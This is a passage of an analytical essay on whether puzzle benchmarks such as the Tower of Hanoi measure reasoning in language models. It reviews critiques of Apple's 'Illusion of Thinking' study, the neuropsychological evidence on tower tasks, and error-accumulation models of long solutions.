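Lawsen also changed the form of the answer. The prompt asked for a function in Lua, a small programming language, that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all reportedly did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Written out, the solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens, five times Apple's limit. A program that produces it needs only a few lines:

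```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print("disk " .. n .. ": " .. from .. " to " .. to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end

hanoi(15, "A", "C", "B")
```

The function implements the recursive solution, and each of its two calls to itself handles one transfer of the smaller stack. The list of moves appears only when a computer runs the program.

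The evidence for Lawsen's result is thin. Lawsen gives no percentages or number of trials, and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for reliable statistics. But the basic finding is easy to believe. According to The Decoder, Chan also points out that models can instantly write a Python script for the 15-disk puzzle.

The more serious problem is that the program is equally hard to write for every size of tower. The number 15 occurs only in the last line, and changing it to 5 or 50 leaves the function the same. Lawsen's heading for this experiment, "Alternative Representations Restore Performance", suggests that the models succeeded on a puzzle far beyond the size at which they had collapsed, but a larger tower could not have made them collapse on the new task.

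But this also helps the critics. If the same few lines solve every tower, a model can know the whole method and still fail on tall towers. The collapse must then come from something that grows with the tower, such as the length of the answer or the number of arrangements to track.

### Is a longer solution a harder problem?

Apple's team measured difficulty within each puzzle by its size, and also compared accuracy with the minimum number of moves. Lawsen argues that using the number of moves to measure difficulty conflates the work of carrying out a solution with the difficulty of finding it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives each next move, however many disks there are. In Blocks World, the solutions are much shorter, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large case. On this view, it is unsurprising that models can write more than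 100 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi but fail at other puzzles with much shorter solutions.

Lawsen supports this with a table that gives the Tower of Hanoi a "branching factor" of 1, meaning one option at each step. The puzzle has only one option per step, and is easy in Lawsen's sense, only for a model that already knows the rule. The smallest disk can always go to either of the other two pegs, and there is usually one legal move with another disk, so a model without the rule has three options at almost every step.

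Shojaee and colleagues reply that the number of options cannot explain their results either. River Crossing offers more options per step than the Tower of Hanoi, but an 11-move River Crossing solution still involves a far smaller search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. The reply holds if the model searches for its moves. But a model that follows the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search, and a short River Crossing puzzle could well be harder for it.

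Both sides agree that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Within the Tower of Hanoi, the critics have the stronger argument. The procedure is the same at every size, so the results show how long a model can keep following it, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard a problem the model can solve.

### Tools and the "agentic gap"

Some critics would go further and let the model run the programs it writes. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) of Pfizer argue that the Apple study measured an "agentic gap", a lack of means to carry out a plan. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini on River Crossing. Without tools, the model failed puzzles such as five pairs with a three-person boat, and sometimes called these solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved the five-pair puzzle by breadth-first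 search, which tries every sequence of one crossing, then every sequence of two, and so on until one works.

They then raised the number to 20 pairs, with a four-person boat, which made the puzzle too large for such a search. GPT-4o, an older, non-reasoning model, wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong method and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini also started with a wrong method, but it ran a simulation, found the error and switched to moving people in pairs, which worked.

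The 20-pair puzzle is less impressive than its size suggests. In a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and repeating this takes any number of pairs over the river without separating an actor from their agent. Twenty pairs need 37 crossings this way. The method doesn't work for five pairs with a boat for three, so the larger puzzle may well be easier. The evidence is also slight, since Khan and colleagues cite only one conversation for each condition. The false claims of impossibility are also hard to reconcile with their view that only execution failed, because concluding that a solvable puzzle has no solution is a mistake in reasoning, even if losing track of pieces led to it.

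The more useful result is the difference between the two models. Both had Python, and only one noticed that its method was wrong. Khan and colleagues propose testing every model both with and without tools, and the three possible versions of a puzzle do ask for different things:

| Task | Who carries out the steps | Can the model test its method? |
|---|---|---|
| List every move | The model | Only by reasoning |
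| Write a program | A computer, afterwards | Only by reasoning |
| Write and run a program | A computer, during the attempt | Yes, by running it |

Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT already include a code interpreter. Testing the model with its tools makes sense for someone who wants to know what an AI system can do at work, but it doesn't show what the model itself contributes, which is what the Apple team wanted to measure.

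### Apple's reply

Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools would raise the scores without improving the reasoning, and they illustrate this with a student who has to integrate by hand. They add that a model's training data probably included standard programs for these puzzles, so the model's success with one would show nothing about how well it understands the problem or applies the rules.

The comparison with the student fits a ready-made solver better than it fits Lawsen's test, where the models had no software to call on and had to write the program themselves. A student who wrote a correct program for integration would have shown a good deal of understanding, unless they had copied it. So the reply depends on its second point, about memory, which is strong because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model trained on large amounts of code will have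 seen many versions of the function above.

Marcus connects this objection to his older argument about generalisation. In support, he cites LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to exclude those that models had already seen. Scores on its hard problems fell to zero. That result is from June 2025 and does not show how well current models can solve new programming problems.

The objection about memory also applies to Apple's own test, since a model could recall the moves for a small tower just as it could recall a program. Shojaee and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. They use it to argue that effective tool use does not require comprehension. But the person in the room succeeds by following a procedure without error.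 A model must do the same to write out a long list of moves, so if the thought experiment counts against programs, it also counts against perfect lists.

The Apple team accepts that testing models with tools is informative when the program for a puzzle is not already known and the model has to work it out. This is close to what the more careful critics want, and it suggests a fairer test than Lawsen's. The function above works only when all the disks start on one peg. From a scrambled arrangement it produces illegal moves, so a model would have to adapt the method. An experimenter could also add an unfamiliar rule, such as forbidding a certain disk from resting on the middle peg, after checking that the puzzle would still have a solution. Recall alone could not easily explain a model's success in writing correct programs for many such variants.

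A model that writes a correct program in Lawsen's test has the general method in a usable form, so ignorance of the method cannot explain why it fails on tall towers. But the test does not show whether the model worked out the method or remembered it, whether it uses the method when it lists moves, or whether it can carry out the method itself, since a computer runs the program. People who define reasoning as finding a procedure can treat the program as a purer measure than the list of moves, in Hu and Frank's sense, if they can rule out recall. The Apple team's definition includes executing the steps, so the program leaves out part of what they set out to measure.

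## The view that tower tasks do not isolate planning

Shojaee and colleagues disagree with their critics about why models fail tower puzzles, but both sides assume that a well-designed puzzle could measure reasoning or planning. Many neuropsychologists doubt that one can, even in people. They accept that some people are much better than others at tower tasks and that patients with certain brain injuries tend to do badly, but they question whether "planning" is the right name for the difference. A low score may come from poor planning, low general ability, a small working memory or difficulty resisting a tempting move.

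Researchers still disagree about what Tower of London scores measure. Brancaccio and colleagues list three current interpretations: high-level control of thought and action, a lower-level kind of procedural planning, and working memory demands.

### Shallice's patients

Tim Shallice designed the Tower of London to test a theory about the frontal lobes. He and the psychologist Donald Norman had proposed that people carry out familiar actions, such as making tea, through learned routines that need little attention, while a "supervisory attentional system" handles new situations that no routine fits. If that system depends on the frontal lobes, patients with frontal damage should struggle with an unfamiliar task that requires them to work out the order of the steps. Shallice adapted the Tower of Hanoi into a set of short problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

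In *Specific Impairments of Planning* (1982), Shallice compared patients with injuries in different parts of the brain. Those with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere showed the clearest deficit, and he inferred that this damage had impaired planning in particular. *The Effects of Adult Ageing and Culture on the Tower of London Task* (Phillips, Lawrie and colleagues, 2021) cites this study and two later ones as evidence that patients with damage to the sides of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, are slower on tower tasks and need more moves.

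In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the theory predicted a difference between groups and the difference appeared, which supports the planning interpretation. But frontal damage also tends to weaken working memory and the ability to suppress unwanted responses, as Phillips and colleagues note, and either weakness could lower a tower score. The inference is also circular if psychologists attribute planning to the frontal lobes because frontal patients fail tower tasks, and then use those failures to show that tower tasks measure planning.

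Tower tasks do not always distinguish people with brain injuries from healthy people. Cockburn (1995), in *Performance on the Tower of London test after severe head injury*, compared 20 patients who had severe, diffuse injuries with healthy people of similar age and education. The Tower of London did not separate the groups well, but two other common tests of frontal function did: verbal fluency, in which people list as many words of a given kind as they can, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which they must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. With only 20 patients, the study could have missed a moderate deficit on the Tower of London, although the sample was large enough to show differences on the other two tests. Either these patients could still plan, or the test was not sensitive enough to detect their difficulties.

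### Moving a disk the wrong way

In 1995, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman questioned whether the frontal lobes are implicated in "planning" functions and offered a different explanation of frontal patients' failures. They gave the Tower of Hanoi to patients with prefrontal damage and to healthy people. The patients did worse, and Goel and Grafman attributed this to goal-subgoal conflicts, the apparent backward steps that a solution requires, rather than to a general inability to look ahead.

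Two disks are enough to show such a conflict. Suppose the larger disk, disk 2, is on peg A, disk 1 is on peg C, and the goal is to have both on peg C.

| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C | Disks on the goal peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Disk 1 from C to B | 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Disk 2 from A to C | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Disk 1 from B to C | – | – | 2, 1 | 2 |

Disk 1 is already on the right peg, but disk 2 cannot go underneath it, so the first move has to undo the only visible progress. A player who refuses to take a disk off the goal peg has just one other legal move, disk 2 from A to B. That leaves the same problem, so the player can only move disk 2 back and forth between A and B.

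If disk 1 starts on peg B instead, the conflict disappears. The player moves disk 2 to C, then disk 1 to C, and each move puts a disk on its goal peg. A player who only makes moves that make the board look more like the goal will solve this version but fail the other, even though that one needs just one more move.

Goel and Grafman's account depends on what happens when a player reaches the conflict. The player may know that disk 1 has to move but be unable to resist leaving it where it is, which would be a failure of inhibition, the ability to suppress a strong or habitual response. Or the player may never see that disk 1 has to move. This is much harder to distinguish from a failure of planning, because a player would find out by looking three moves ahead. Goel and Grafman allowed for both, describing the patients as failing to see or to resolve the conflict. Their evidence shows where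 on the puzzle patients go wrong, but a defender of the planning interpretation could still say that a conflict is just where planning matters most.

An examiner could tell a failure of inhibition from a failure of planning by asking players to describe their solution before touching the disks. A player who describes the right first move and then makes the wrong one has a problem with inhibition, whereas one who cannot describe it has not found the plan.

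### Splitting executive function into parts

Psychologists class both planning and inhibition as executive functions, the abilities that control other mental processes in pursuit of a goal. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) tried to find out which of these functions the standard tests draw on. They concentrated on shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibition.

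Task impurity affects tests of inhibition too. In the Stroop test, people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the ink colour, which takes inhibition but also colour vision and reading. The antisaccade test asks them to look away from a flash, which also depends on eye movements. In a stop-signal test, they have to withhold a practised key press when a tone sounds, so hearing and reaction speed matter. The impurities differ, and the three tests have little in common except inhibition. Latent-variable analysis uses this by treating each score as partly the product of an underlying ability, the latent variable, and partly of everything peculiar to that test.

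If the peculiarities of the tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, where a loading is the correlation between a test and the latent variable. Suppose that tests 1 and 2 correlate 0.30, tests 1 and 3 correlate 0.20, and tests 2 and 3 correlate 0.24. Writing a, b and c for the three loadings gives

a × b = 0.30, a × c = 0.20, b × c = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.25, so a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.4. The shared ability therefore explains only 25%, 36% and 16% of the variation in the three tests. Each test is a poor measure of that ability, but a researcher can estimate it from all three together. The researcher can then examine how strongly a more complicated task depends on each latent variable while holding the others constant.

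Miyake and colleagues gave 137 college students a set of simple tests for each function and five complex tasks. The three functions were separable but moderately correlated, and the complex tasks drew on them differently.

| Complex task | What it involves | Most strongly related function |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Finding a sorting rule that changes | Shifting |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moving disks to a goal arrangement | Inhibition |
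| Random number generation | Producing numbers in no pattern | Inhibition and updating |
| Operation span | Remembering items while doing sums | Updating |
| Dual task | Doing two things at once | None of the three |

The Tower of Hanoi result agrees with Goel and Grafman's account, using healthy students and a quite different method. People who are good at looking away from a flash or ignoring a printed word also tend to be good at solving the puzzle, as one would expect if its main difficulty is resisting the obvious move.

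But the analysis could not have found that the tower measures planning, because planning was not among the three functions it included. Any contribution from planning would have been left unexplained or attributed to a function that correlates with planning. The result therefore shows that inhibition matters more to the Tower of Hanoi than shifting and updating do. Finding out whether inhibition also matters more than planning would require several different tests of planning in the same analysis.

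Later research has also cast doubt on whether the three functions are distinct. In a systematic review, Karr and colleagues (2018) examined similar analyses covering 46 samples and found that they supported inconsistent models. Some models had a single executive ability, while others had a general ability plus narrower ones but no separate inhibition factor. If inhibition is not distinct from general executive ability, then the claim that the Tower of Hanoi measures inhibition may mean little more than that people with good executive control do well on it.

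A clinical comparison also provides some evidence against the inhibition account. Rajabi, Kamran and Joukar KamalAbadi (2022), in *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents*, tested 52 adolescents with this disorder, a preoccupation with imagined defects in one's appearance, and 52 healthy ones. The patients were slower and made more errors on the Stroop test, but the groups did not differ significantly in performance on the Tower of London. If the tower mainly measured inhibition, the group with weaker inhibition should have done worse on it. However, the Stroop differences were small, and a noisy tower test could easily miss any resulting difference in performance. Miyake and colleagues also used a different test, the Tower of Hanoi, which may require a different amount of inhibition.

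### Do the towers agree with other tests?

If the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London both measure planning, people who do well on one should do well on the other. In 1997, Humes, Welsh and colleagues gave both tests to the same people and found only a modest correlation. The same year, Kafer and Hunter gave healthy adults the Tower of London and three other tests that clinicians use to assess planning or problem solving. Their results did not support a single latent ability behind all four, so they questioned whether the tests measure what they appear to measure.

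The two tower tasks may also depend on different abilities. Phillips and colleagues cite studies in which Tower of London scores correlated with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not with working memory. One of these studies found that working memory did contribute to performance on the Tower of Hanoi. Other studies link working memory to the Tower of London as well, so this difference between the tasks is uncertain. But if it holds even partly, clinicians cannot treat the two as interchangeable measures of planning.

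Even on a single tower task, the choice of score matters. Examiners can record problems solved, extra moves, broken rules, time before the first move and time spent moving. Brancaccio and colleagues warn that these may not measure the same construct. Phillips and colleagues tested 191 younger and older adults in Britain and Malaysia. The older adults solved fewer problems and moved more slowly, but the age groups did not differ significantly in the time before their first move, so a researcher who recorded only this "planning time" would have concluded that age made no difference.

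The difference in accuracy between younger and older adults was also larger in Malaysia (1.06 standard deviations) than in Britain (0.43, just short of statistical significance). Phillips and colleagues suggest that the Malaysian participants may have been less familiar with such tasks, which would have made the tasks more demanding for the older adults among them. If so, part of the score reflects experience with puzzles and tests.

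In *Assessment of Motor Planning and Inhibition Performance in Non-Clinical Sample*, Tyburski, Kerestey and colleagues (2021) gave 95 young adults a harder Tower of London with five disks and a go/no-go task, in which people press a key for one letter and hold back for another. When they analyzed the scores together, the time before the first move on the tower grouped with errors and reaction times on the go/no-go task. Extra moves and execution time formed a second group. They named the first group "planning inhibition", but general caution could produce the same pattern, because cautious people take their time on both tasks.

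A problem-by-problem analysis is harder to reconcile with a single planning ability. Thinking times on the more difficult problems grouped together, but extra moves and execution time formed a separate group for each problem. How efficiently someone solved one problem was therefore a poor predictor of how efficiently they solved the next. Some of this grouping is unavoidable, because extra moves on a problem add to its execution time. Even so, a strong ability to plan should also have made efficiency correlate across problems.

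### The problem of unreliable scores

Correlations may also be low because the tests are too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists call the consistency of a score its reliability. One common measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, reflects how strongly the items of a test correlate with one another and usually ranges from 0 to 1. Another is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions.

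Unreliability limits validity. The expected correlation between two tests equals the correlation between the underlying abilities multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the abilities behind two tower tasks correlate 0.80 and each test has a reliability of 0.50, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.80 × √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.40. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this that the tasks measure largely different abilities, when they measure nearly the same ability unreliably.

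Such low values are realistic. According to Rajabi and colleagues, Michalec and colleagues found alphas between 0.33 and 0.60 for a version of the Tower of London. A test with a reliability of 0.33 could not be expected to correlate above about 0.57 (the square root of 0.33) even with a perfect measure of planning.

Tyburski and colleagues gave 20 adults the Tower of London twice, eight weeks apart, using different problems of similar difficulty the second time. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no score correlated significantly between the two sessions. But with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant even without that correction, so the study could have missed moderate reliability.

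They also found a very large practice effect. People spent much less time thinking before the first move in the second session, even though the problems had changed. This is awkward for a test of the supervisory system, which is supposed to deal with new situations, because a tower task is new only the first time someone does it. The second session may measure how well people have learned to solve towers, so a low correlation between sessions could reflect a change in what the test measures as well as noise.

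### A better set of problems

Defenders of the Tower of London think that much of the trouble comes from badly chosen problems. Researchers have usually judged difficulty by the minimum number of moves, but problems of the same length can differ greatly in their demands. Tyburski and colleagues describe a proposal by Christoph Kaller and colleagues to also consider search depth, the number of intermediate moves before the first ball can go into its final position. Another feature is goal hierarchy, or how clearly the goal arrangement shows the order in which the balls must reach their places. A tall stack makes the order obvious because the bottom ball must arrive first.

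Two four-move problems show the difference in search depth. In the first, the tall peg holds green, red and blue, from bottom to top. The goal is red alone on the tall peg and green on top of blue on the middle peg. The player can first put blue in its final place, then move red to the short peg, green onto blue and red back to the tall peg. The second problem is the exchange of red and green described earlier, with red on top of green on the tall peg and blue already in place on the middle one. The player must make two moves that put nothing in its final place before red can go to the bottom of the tall peg. The search depth is zero in the first problem and two in the second, although the problems would be rated equally hard if only moves were counted.

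If a test mixes such problems without regard to their structure, two people can get the same total for different reasons, and scores on the items will correlate weakly with one another. To address this, Kaller and colleagues balanced the problems in the Freiburg version of the test (TOL-F) for structural features as well as length. Köstering, Kaller and colleagues then gave the test to healthy young adults twice, one week apart. Rajabi and colleagues report that the correlation between the two accuracy scores was 0.739. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between the two scores, was 0.734 for people's relative positions and 0.690 for their actual scores.

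These coefficients are respectable and much higher than an alpha of 0.33, although the two kinds are not strictly comparable. They are high enough for comparing groups, but the test is still imprecise for an individual patient. With a reliability of 0.734, the standard error of a score is √(1 − 0.734) times the group's standard deviation, or about half of it. The usual 95% range around a person's score therefore extends about one standard deviation in each direction, so the range for an average score reaches down to the weakest sixth of the group and up to the strongest sixth.

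Tyburski and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Köstering's partly to their correction for multiple comparisons. But such a correction changes only which coefficients count as significant, not their size. The longer interval, smaller sample and different version of the test are more likely reasons.

The defenders also have clinical evidence. Brancaccio and colleagues cite work by Köstering and colleagues that found distinct patterns of planning impairment among patients, using a latent-class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their results. These patterns are more informative than a total score. If one group of patients fails only when the search is deep and another fails whenever the order of the moves isn't clear from the goal, their problems probably differ, and an examiner can look for the cause of each.

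The high retest correlation is a good answer to the complaint that tower scores are noisy, but it only partly answers Goel and Grafman, because a reliable test of inhibition would have one too. The balanced problems allow a more direct check because researchers can vary search depth while keeping the number of moves constant. If accuracy falls as the search gets deeper, that supports planning as an explanation. But deeper searches also require holding more moves in mind, and often making more moves with no visible progress, so even a balanced set cannot fully separate planning from the other explanations.

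### What follows for machines

Researchers have given tower tasks to language models as measures of planning. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* (2024) includes the Tower of London in a set of tests of prefrontal function and describes it as reliable and valid in patients and healthy people. It also mentions evidence that the test requires good visuospatial skills.

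A reliability coefficient describes only how consistently a test ranks the members of a particular group, so a correlation of 0.739 among young adults does not show how consistently the test would rank language models. Running a model 25 times on the same puzzle gives a more precise estimate of its success rate but does not establish whether the test ranks models consistently. The visuospatial demands also change when the model receives a written description of the pegs instead of a picture.

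Inferring that a model cannot plan because it fails tower tasks assumes that these tasks measure planning, and the human evidence for that assumption is mixed. Critics of Apple's study face a similar difficulty. A shorter answer format or fairer scoring can remove some confounds, but the tasks may still measure something other than planning, which is the harder problem. Both sides could make narrower claims without using the word "planning", for example that a certain model cannot write out the solution for ten disks.

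Explanations from neuropsychology can still guide experiments on machines if researchers test them afresh. Goel and Grafman's account predicts where errors should fall. In the shortest solution for a full tower, each disk travels round the pegs in one direction, so it must leave the goal peg on about a third of its moves. In an eight-disk tower, the disks, from largest to smallest, leave the goal peg 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 21 and 42 times, which accounts for 81 of the 255 moves. If a model's main weakness is a pull towards arrangements that resemble the goal, these moves should make up a much larger share of its first errors than of the moves it faced. If it errs at random, the two shares should be about equal.

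An analysis like Miyake and colleagues' would be much harder to repeat with language models. It needs many test-takers whose abilities vary somewhat independently, and 137 students provide that better than 137 models would. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Their scores on tests of planning, inhibition and arithmetic could all rise together for that reason alone, which would make separate abilities look like one. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models of similar overall strength, or by training copies of one model to differ in a single skill and checking whether their tower scores also differ.

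## Does a long solution test more than accumulated slips?

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a solver that understands ten disks as well as five will still score worse on ten if it makes occasional slips. This length confound is present in the experiments of Shojaee and colleagues. Researchers dispute whether slips at a steady rate could produce the whole collapse, or whether models also get worse at individual moves as the number of disks grows.

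### How a small error rate becomes a cliff

Let p be per-move accuracy, the probability that a move is correct given that all earlier moves were. A solver gets the first two moves right with probability p × p, and all M moves of a solution with probability p^M.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every move and that one wrong move ruins the solution. The second assumption holds for illegal moves in Apple's experiment, but only roughly for legal wrong moves, because a solver could notice a detour and undo it.

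A tower with N disks needs 2^N − 1 moves, so a solver that gets each move right with independent probability p has a p^(2^N − 1) chance of solving it. The table gives this chance for a solver that gets one move in 100 wrong and for one that gets one in 1,000 wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Success at p = 0.99 | Success at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
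| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

The first solver has the same probability p of getting each move right, however many disks the tower has, yet its accuracy on whole puzzles seems to collapse at about eight disks. Adding a disk turns M moves into 2M + 1, so the success rate drops from p^M to (p^M)² × p, slightly less than its square. Squaring barely changes a number close to 1 but quickly shrinks a smaller one, so the curve is flat at first and then steep.

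Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the longest task a model can complete with a given success rate s is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Halving the error rate doubles the length a model can manage, but this adds only about one disk to the tower it can solve. To solve 12 disks half the time, a model can make only about one error in 5,900 moves. The height at which models fail therefore compresses the differences in their reliability, and two models that fail one disk apart may differ twofold in error rate.

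The same arithmetic applies to tokens. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports results for Mamba models, an alternative to the usual design of language models, trained on towers of up to eight disks. On 12 disks, the models got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but the share of solutions that were entirely correct varied with the random starting point of training. If errors were independent and each of the 4,095 moves were a single token, 99.75% accuracy would give an entirely correct solution about once in 28,000 attempts.

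A single error rate cannot explain the results on all four of Apple's puzzles, however. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to them, using an example error rate of 5% per step. At that rate, a solver would complete the 11-move River Crossing puzzle 57% of the time and the 31-move tower 20% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing and almost always solved the tower. The paper attributes this to a higher error rate in River Crossing, where each crossing has to be checked against everyone's position. That is plausible, but it means that comparisons between puzzles should use the error rate per move.

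### The token limit is further away

A model can also run out of tokens, but only on towers taller than those where the collapse began. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, so a budget of 64,000 is enough for 12 disks but not 13. If the model writes the list in both its reasoning and its answer, the budget is enough for only 11.

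An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit much lower by assuming that a model rewrites its whole list of moves after every move. The total would then be 10 + 20 + … + 10M = 5M(M + 1) tokens, or 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven, and the limit would fall almost exactly where the models began to fail. Lawsen dropped the assumption after readers pointed out that models do not write their solutions this way.

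Shojaee and colleagues have since removed towers of more than 12 disks from their results. They also note that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution, roughly 10% of the way through for ten disks. This is a good argument against the token limit as the cause of failure, but not against accumulated slips. A solver that gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 makes its first error at about move 100 on average, however tall the tower. That is 10% of the way through the solution for ten disks and 2% for 12.

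### Where the first failures fall

The first-failure move, the position of the first illegal or wrong move, allows a closer test of the constant-error account. One correction is necessary first. On a short tower, some attempts finish before their first slip would have happened, and these count as successes. The failures that remain are the early ones, so their average position is lower than 1 / (1 − p). For attempts that fail, it is

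1 / (1 − p) − M × p^M / (1 − p^M).

For an eight-disk tower, which takes 255 moves, with p = 0.99, this gives 100 − 21 = 79. The table compares such predictions with the positions Shojaee and colleagues describe.

| Disks | Predicted mean at p = 0.99 | Predicted median at p = 0.99 | Reported first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 62 | Around 40 in one passage, 50 in another |
| 10 | 100 | 69 | Around 100 |
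| 12 | 100 | 69 | Sometimes below 50 |

The ten-disk result fits a 1% error rate well. The eight-disk result is too early for that rate if "typically" refers to the mean, because with about 23 failed attempts the mean should vary by only about 13 moves between experiments. If it refers to the median, the difference is within ordinary sampling error. Shojaee and colleagues see a failure before move 50 with 12 disks as a sign that models apply their methods inconsistently, since the same model got past move 100 with ten disks. But at p = 0.99, 39% of attempts fail before move 50 and 37% get through the first 100 moves, so one attempt of each kind would be unremarkable. An average below 50 would be harder to explain at that error rate.

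They also report that reasoning models got further into the solution on average than standard models but varied more, and suggest that the reasoning is unstable. A constant error rate would also produce greater variation. The standard deviation of the first-failure move on a long solution would then be almost equal to its mean, so a model that gets twice as far on average would also vary about twice as much.

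Accuracy is a stronger test than the position of the first failure, and it counts against the constant-error account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time. Suppose it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, or 96%. Eight disks take 255 / 31 ≈ 8.2 times as many moves, so a constant error rate predicts a success rate of 0.96^8.2, or about 71%. Even if the model was lucky and its true rate on five disks was 85%, the predicted rate for eight is 26%. Its actual accuracy on eight disks was near zero.

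The first 31 moves of an eight-disk solution are also the five-disk solution with two pegs swapped. A model that almost always solves the five-disk puzzle should get past move 31 of the eight-disk puzzle almost every time, and past move 50 in about 94% of attempts. If its first error typically comes at move 40 or 50, its error rate is higher on the eight-disk puzzle or rises soon after move 31.

DeepSeek-R1 fits the account much better. Its 18.2% accuracy on eight disks implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move, which predicts 3% accuracy on nine disks. At that rate, 25 attempts would usually produce one success or none, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the model's accuracy had collapsed by nine disks.

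Part of Claude's steeper decline may come from answers that stopped early, which Igbinedion and colleagues found to be common in this model. The error rate may also rise along the solution for reasons unrelated to reasoning. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent error rate fitted their data poorly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up as a model processes a long run of similar tokens, and that the model picks a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

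1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²)).

In the next table, each account has been set to give 50% success on a solution of 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 63 | 65% | 83% |
| 127 | 41% | 35% |
| 255 | 17% | 10% |

The second curve is closer to Claude's near-perfect start and sudden fall, and more error directions would make it steeper still. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. It generally fitted well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the fit does not prove that this mechanism is right. It does show that a fall steeper than p^M is not enough to establish a limit on reasoning.

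### Turning off the randomness

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to test whether the collapse comes from randomly sampling a long list of moves. The model then failed at eight disks, one fewer than with sampling. It also failed the four-block puzzles in Blocks World, but solved 44.1% of them with sampling. They concluded that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse.

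This conclusion is sound, but it does not rule out accumulated error. A model that gives the right token a probability of 98% may still sample a wrong one, which cannot happen at temperature zero. But if the model gives a wrong token a probability of 60%, temperature zero makes the error certain. A longer solution has more positions where the model's first choice could be wrong. If the first choice is wrong at 1% of positions, scattered at random, a 255-move solution has an 8% chance of avoiding them all.

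The test also provides less evidence than it seems to, because it used only one start and one goal for each number of disks. At temperature zero, repeated attempts at the same puzzle should be almost identical, so the result for each tower is close to a single observation. Accuracy can then only be near 0% or near 100%, and any failure will appear as a sudden collapse. The better performance with sampling suggests that some of the wrong choices were avoidable, because a model that sometimes takes its second choice can get past a position where its first choice is wrong.

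### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The decline looked much the same at temperature zero.

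The error rate on individual turns also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers their accuracy. Very large models were nearly perfect under the same conditions. But all of these models did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to follow a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

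Self-conditioning is a poor explanation for the collapse on towers because one wrong move already makes the whole solution wrong, however many more follow. For the same reason, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* is mistaken to treat p^M as an upper limit on success when one error makes the next more likely. Errors that cluster leave more solutions with no errors. Suppose that a solver gets each of two moves wrong 10% of the time. It gets both right 81% of the time if the errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together.

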